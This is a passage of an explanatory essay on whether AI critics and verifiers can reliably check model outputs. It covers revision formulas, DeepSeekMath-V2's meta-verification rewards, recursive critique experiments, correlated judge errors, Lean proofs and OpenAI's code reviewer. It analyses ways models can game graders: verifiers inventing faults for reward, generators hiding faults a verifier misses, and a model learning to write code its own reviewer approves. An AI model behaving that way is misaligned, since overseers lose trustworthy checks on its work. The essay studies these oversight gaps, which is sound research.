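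Zhang also tried five ways of asking 11 models to reconsider their answers to reading-comprehension questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request lowered it least. More forceful requests to switch turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Chang and Geng had found something similar with a stern auditor.

The effect of a revision follows from three numbers. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at the start, *r* the share of wrong answers that the revision repairs, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

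(1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*,

which is positive only if *a* is less than *r*/(*r* + *h*). Llama 3.1 70B repaired 35 per cent of its wrong answers on the reading questions and spoiled only 5.4 per cent of its right ones. It still ended up slightly worse, because it had been right 89 per cent of the time and the threshold was about 87.

The formula also gives the accuracy above which a revision method that looks safe does more harm than good. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested two methods on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One corrected 40.8 per cent of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5 per cent of right ones, while the other corrected 47.1 per cent and spoiled 4.5 per cent. If those rates stayed the same, the first method would start to lower accuracy once the model was right more than about 84 per cent of the time, and the second once it was right more than about 91 per cent. A method that helped an earlier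 proponent may therefore hurt a more accurate successor, even if it spoils the same small share of right answers.

Accuracy remains limited even when a model revises its answers repeatedly. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes that each round repairs a constant share of wrong answers, *r*, and spoils a constant share of right ones, *h*, and its tests support this assumption. Accuracy then moves towards *r*/(*r* + *h*), wherever it started. If *r* is 20 per cent and *h* is 5 per cent, that level is 80 per cent, so a model that begins at 60 per cent improves, while one that begins at 90 per cent drops to 87.5 per cent after one round and keeps falling.

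Experiments with a separate critic give mixed results. In *ProCrit* (2026), a critic helped another model detect sarcasm in posts that combine text and images. Accuracy rose from 82.5 to 84.0 per cent after one round of criticism and revision. Four more rounds made little difference, with accuracy staying between 83.8 and 84.2 per cent.

Accuracy was less stable in *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested up to four rounds on harder questions. It fell at least once in 9 of 11 set-ups, and the paper names criticism of correct steps as one cause. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy for a pairing of GLM-5.1 and Nemotron rose from 63.3 to 80.0 per cent, then fell to 70.0. The percentages suggest the set had only 30 problems, so the drop was probably a net loss of three correct answers. But on graduate-level science questions,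 Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS 20B rose from 68.2 per cent after the first round to 73.2 after the third, then fell to 67.7 after the fourth. Stopping after the third round would have kept the gain, but knowing to stop there would have required an answer key.

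## Checking the critic

Critics make many kinds of mistake, so the case for using one depends on a fourth premise, that something can keep a critic's errors from doing harm. A second critic could check the first, but it is also a fallible model, so it seems to need a third, and the checking could go on without end.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) presents a pessimistic view of this regress: "A finite tower always has an uncertified top". The argument draws on Rice's theorem, which shows that no single method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The theorem is a good reason not to expect a guarantee about everything a general AI system might do. But a particular objection can still be settled, for example by giving the list −4, −2 to the program that starts with 0 and seeing that it returns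 0.

The regress matters little if each check is easier than the one before, or if the chain ends in a check that doesn't rely on a model's opinion. The Chinese company DeepSeek built a proof-checking system largely on the hope that checks get easier.

### How DeepSeek trained a checker for its checker

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs in ordinary language. They started with the verifier. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. The verifier had to list a proof's faults and then give its own score.

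The researchers trained the verifier by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. At first the reward was *F* × *S*. *F* is 1 if the report follows the required format and 0 if it doesn't. *S* is 1 minus the difference between the verifier's score and the mathematicians' score, so a correctly formatted report that gives 0.5 to a perfect proof earns a reward of 0.5.

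Nothing in this formula depends on the faults that the verifier lists. It could give a bad proof the right score, invent a reason, and earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore added *meta-verification*, which checks whether the faults a critic reports exist and justify its verdict. Mathematicians scored a set of the verifier's reports, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier to match those scores. They then multiplied the meta-verifier's score, *M*, into the reward:

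reward = *F* × *S* × *M*

The table shows the effect on a proof that the mathematicians scored 0, assuming that the meta-verifier makes no mistakes:

| Verifier's report | Old reward | *M* | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the proof 0 and names a real fatal fault | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scores it 0 and names a real fault and an imaginary one | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scores it 0 and names only an imaginary fault | 1 | 0 | 0 |
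| Scores it 1 and reports no faults | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Averaging *S* and *M* instead of multiplying them would still have given the verifier in the third row half the reward for its invention.

On proofs held back from training, the meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's own scores stayed as accurate. But the meta-verifier had also supplied part of the reward in training. A model trained on a grader's ratings will usually get better ratings from that grader, even if it has partly learned the grader's weaknesses, so ratings from mathematicians would have been better evidence.

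*AdvancedMathBench* reports a more independent test. It compares two verifiers with experts on 94 new proofs. One verifier was trained with rewards for correct verdicts alone, and the other with rewards for good reasons as well. The verifier also rewarded for its reasons rejected 72.1 per cent of the invalid proofs, against 67.3 per cent for the other, and accepted about the same share of valid ones. This suggests that better reasons can lead to better verdicts, though the difference is no more than four or five proofs.

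### A proof-writer that marks its own work

Shao and colleagues next used the verifier's scores to train a generator, the model that writes the proofs. Because the generator tended to rate its own flawed proofs as correct, they based 76 per cent of the reward on the proof and 24 per cent on the generator's self-assessment, which had to be accurate and pass meta-verification.

Under this scheme, a generator that writes a worthless proof and correctly explains what is wrong with it gets a reward of 0.24. If it calls the same proof perfect, it gets nothing. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1, so the generator does best by finding and fixing the proof's faults before it answers.

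These rewards depend on which faults the verifier detects. If the verifier misses a fault, a generator that also misses or hides it still earns the full reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies, describes how this makes a verifier's errors part of the behaviour of the model it trains.

Mathematicians did check the finished system's best competition proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. On the hardest problems, it revised its proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 of the checks it ran. These results are strong evidence that the verifier was useful, but they don't show how much meta-verification contributed.

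### Labelling proofs without mathematicians

As the generator improved, its remaining errors became subtler and the mathematicians needed longer to mark its proofs. Shao and colleagues replaced them with an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier analyses each proof *n* times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the system runs *m* meta-verifications of it. The analysis counts as valid if a majority confirm its findings.
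3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the proof its lowest score. If at least *k* of them are valid, the proof receives that score.
4. If no analysis has reported a legitimate fault, the proof receives a 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure.

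Repeating the analysis makes the verifier more likely to notice a fault. If each analysis has a 20 per cent chance of noticing a certain flaw, 16 independent analyses will all miss it only 3 per cent of the time. Repetition also produces more false alarms. If each analysis has a 5 per cent chance of inventing a fault in a correct proof, 16 analyses will raise at least one false alarm for 56 per cent of correct proofs. The majority votes are meant to remove these false alarms.

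But repetition cannot reveal a fault that the verifier never detects. All *n* analyses will approve the proof, and the meta-verifier will have no objection to examine. The proof receives a 1, and the next verifier trains on that label, which trains it to keep missing the same kind of fault. In the first stage of training, the mathematicians' scores penalised missed errors, as the last row of the table shows, but the automatic labels do not penalise errors that every analysis misses.

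Meta-verification was never meant to catch these cases. Under its scoring rules, a report that finds no faults counts as reasonable even if the proof contains obvious errors. Otherwise the meta-verifier would have to check the whole proof and would just be another verifier. But this means that meta-verification limits only false alarms. *Counsel* (2026), a collection of AI judges' criticisms of other AI agents, has the same gap. People labelled each criticism, for example as "spot on" or "should not have flagged". The collection does not cover errors that the judges never raised, so a meta-verifier trained on it would learn nothing about them.

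### Whether a reported fault is easier to check

Shao and colleagues say that reviewing a reported fault is easier than finding one, and that models need fewer examples to learn to do it. This is plausible, because the critic has already narrowed the search. *PremiseCheck* (2026), which describes a system for fact-checking reviews of scientific papers, includes a reviewer's complaint that a paper lacks a certain baseline (a standard method for comparison), although the paper does report it. Identifying what a paper omits takes knowledge of the field, but anyone can check this complaint by looking for the baseline. In the experiment by Marro and colleagues, panels of models also reached unanimous verdicts on more than 90 per cent of alleged faults.

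Objections that depend on a wider context can be much harder to check. In a talk about the code reviewer she and her colleagues built at OpenAI, Maja Trębacz said that she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and discovered only after an hour of investigation that it was right. Experienced engineers hired by OpenAI to evaluate the comments also found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain.

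In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether criticising a critique is easier than criticising an answer. They gave 32 Chinese graduates multiple-choice questions from public examinations. Some participants answered directly, some first read two people's answers, and some first read two answers and two critiques of them. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3 per cent to 82.5 and then 90.6, while the time per question hardly changed.

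However, participants at the later stages could also draw on more people's work. Wen and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each stage with a majority vote that took about the same total effort. The advantage of the second level of criticism over the first then fell from 8 points to 4 in mathematics, and from about 3 points to almost nothing in English. Each test had only 64 questions, so 4 points is two or three questions.

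Adding more levels of criticism did not keep improving accuracy. When people judged answers and critiques written by AI models, a third level lowered their accuracy in three of four comparisons. When models did all the criticism themselves, they gained little or nothing from extra levels. Given one right and one wrong text to compare, Qwen2.5 14B reached the right answer 55.5 per cent of the time as a critic and 55.7 per cent as a critic of critiques. These models are small and old, and they had to answer the question instead of just deciding whether a reported fault was real. Still, the results give no reason to assume that checking becomes easier at every level.

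Giving the meta-verifier experts' notes makes a much clearer difference. In *AdvancedMathBench*, gpt-oss-120b served as meta-verifier and could read the experts' notes on each proof. It agreed with experts' assessments of the critiques 96.7 per cent of the time. When the same model checked proofs without the notes, it rejected only 38.7 per cent of the invalid ones. DeepSeek's meta-verifier had no notes, so the high agreement rate does not apply to it.

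### Pooling several verdicts

Several critics can also check the same work, but the result depends on how their verdicts are combined. A cautious rule is to accept a proof only if every critic does. *AdvancedMathBench* applied this rule to eight checks by one verifier. The verifier then rejected 85.0 per cent of invalid proofs, up from 77.0, but accepted 79.4 per cent of valid ones, down from 81.4. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* adds a safeguard against false alarms. Its method rewrites a proof in a more formal style and pools objections from several runs, but a separate stage first decides whether each objection is genuine or results from the rewriting.

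Pooling works best when the critics make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair of sentences, and Kohli counted the majority's answer as correct. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

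*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ (phi) is the average correlation between their errors. If their errors are unrelated, φ is 0 and nine judges are worth nine votes. If they always err together, φ is 1 and the panel is worth one vote. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, even a panel of thousands would be worth only about 2.6.

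The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 per cent of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9 per cent of the time. Kohli chose many sentences that people disagree about, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But a test on a different task gave a similar figure of 2.0 votes.

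Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, also found that a group of different judges seldom beat the best single judge at choosing between proofs. In another test, GPT-5 judged 48 proofs that a weaker model had written for two hard olympiad problems. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 approved seven. Showing it a correct solution did not fix this. Neither did taking a majority vote of five judgements, since voting can remove a critic's accidental mistakes but not the ones it makes consistently.

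### Ending the chain with something other than an opinion

If a critic supplies a witness, such as an input that makes a program fail, anyone can check the objection without asking another model. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer of scientific papers that works partly this way. It looks up the cited papers, checks mathematics with an algebra program, and runs code to test numerical claims. To compare reviewers, they planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and counted false alarms on clean copies. A model has to identify a possible error before tools can settle the objection, and with the same prompt and no special tools, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found.

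A test can also give false reassurance. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI models for economic theory, warns that a simulation run with only one set of random numbers may appear to confirm a claim that is false in general. Its author treats each of the verifier's objections as a lead and decides by hand which ones matter. Programmers removed CriticGPT's bad comments in a similar way, and such filtering can stop many false alarms. But the author acknowledges that the filtering can go wrong and that its error rate was not measured.

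People who only filter the critic's objections will never see the errors it missed, so they also have to check some of the work it accepted. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for diagrams of arguments, in which programs check all the diagrams for consistency and people check a small sample for correctness. If people carefully check 300 accepted answers chosen at random and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of all the accepted answers are wrong. But this works only if they can recognise errors when they see them.

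Formal proof checking removes the need to judge each step of a proof. In Lean, a small program called the kernel tests every step against fixed rules, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what the user intended. Suppose a model has to prove that a program finds the largest number in a list, and states this as "the result is at least as large as every number in the list". The faulty program that starts with 0 meets this condition, because 0 is larger than −4 and −2. Lean would rightly accept the proof, but the statement doesn't require the result to be in the list.

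*Grading the Graders* (2026) traces every verification failure it catalogues to this kind of problem. One verifier passed all 42 of its own test cases, but the model it was checking gave it the wrong subproblems. A formal statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so it makes sense for people to focus on checking the statement. But many claims have no agreed formal version, such as the claim that a nurse should report a colleague's mistake.

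### OpenAI's code reviewer

Most code is deployed without a formal proof, so companies have to decide how much to rely on a fallible critic. The reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025 checks every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code. By October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 outside changes a day.

OpenAI favours precision over recall in this reviewer so that programmers will keep using it. It favours recall when it uses automatic checks to train models that write code, because those checks should catch as many mistakes as possible and false alarms matter less when no programmer has to deal with them. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat the two jobs as separate and warn against using one verifier for both.

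Authors changed their code after 53 per cent of the reviewer's comments on changes written by people, and after 46 per cent of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An independent study, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), examined 2,267 review comments by Codex in public Python projects and found that developers had marked a similar share, 54.8 per cent, as resolved. Some earlier tools did much worse. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which programmers addressed 60 per cent of human comments but only 0.9 to 19.2 per cent of comments from AI reviewers.

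None of these figures measures precision. A developer can close a discussion without changing anything, change code because of a mistaken comment, or ignore a correct one. Cynthia and colleagues read 76 discussions of Codex comments that nobody had marked as resolved. Developers had accepted the comment in 17 of them and rejected it as incorrect in 12.

The figures also leave out the bugs that the reviewer missed. If a reviewer commented on only one obvious crash in a thousand changes, developers might act on 100 per cent of its comments. OpenAI did test recall, but only on bugs that people had already identified. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) traced known bugs back to the changes that introduced them and tested whether AI reviewers would have caught them. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6 per cent of the bugs that people had caught before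 accepting the change, but only 64.2 per cent of those they discovered later. Its recall may be lower still on bugs that nobody has discovered.

At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes code and reviews it, so the writer and reviewer may miss the same faults, or the model may learn to write code that its own reviews approve. Trębacz and colleagues say they have no clean way to measure this. They compare how often the reviewer raises useful objections to Codex's code and to people's code, and conclude that it is similarly effective on both. But if the reviewer found fewer problems in Codex's code, the code could be better or the reviewer could be overlooking its faults.

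They also worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee. OpenAI's preference for precision makes this especially risky, because a reviewer that comments only when its confidence is fairly high will leave out many real bugs it detects with less confidence.
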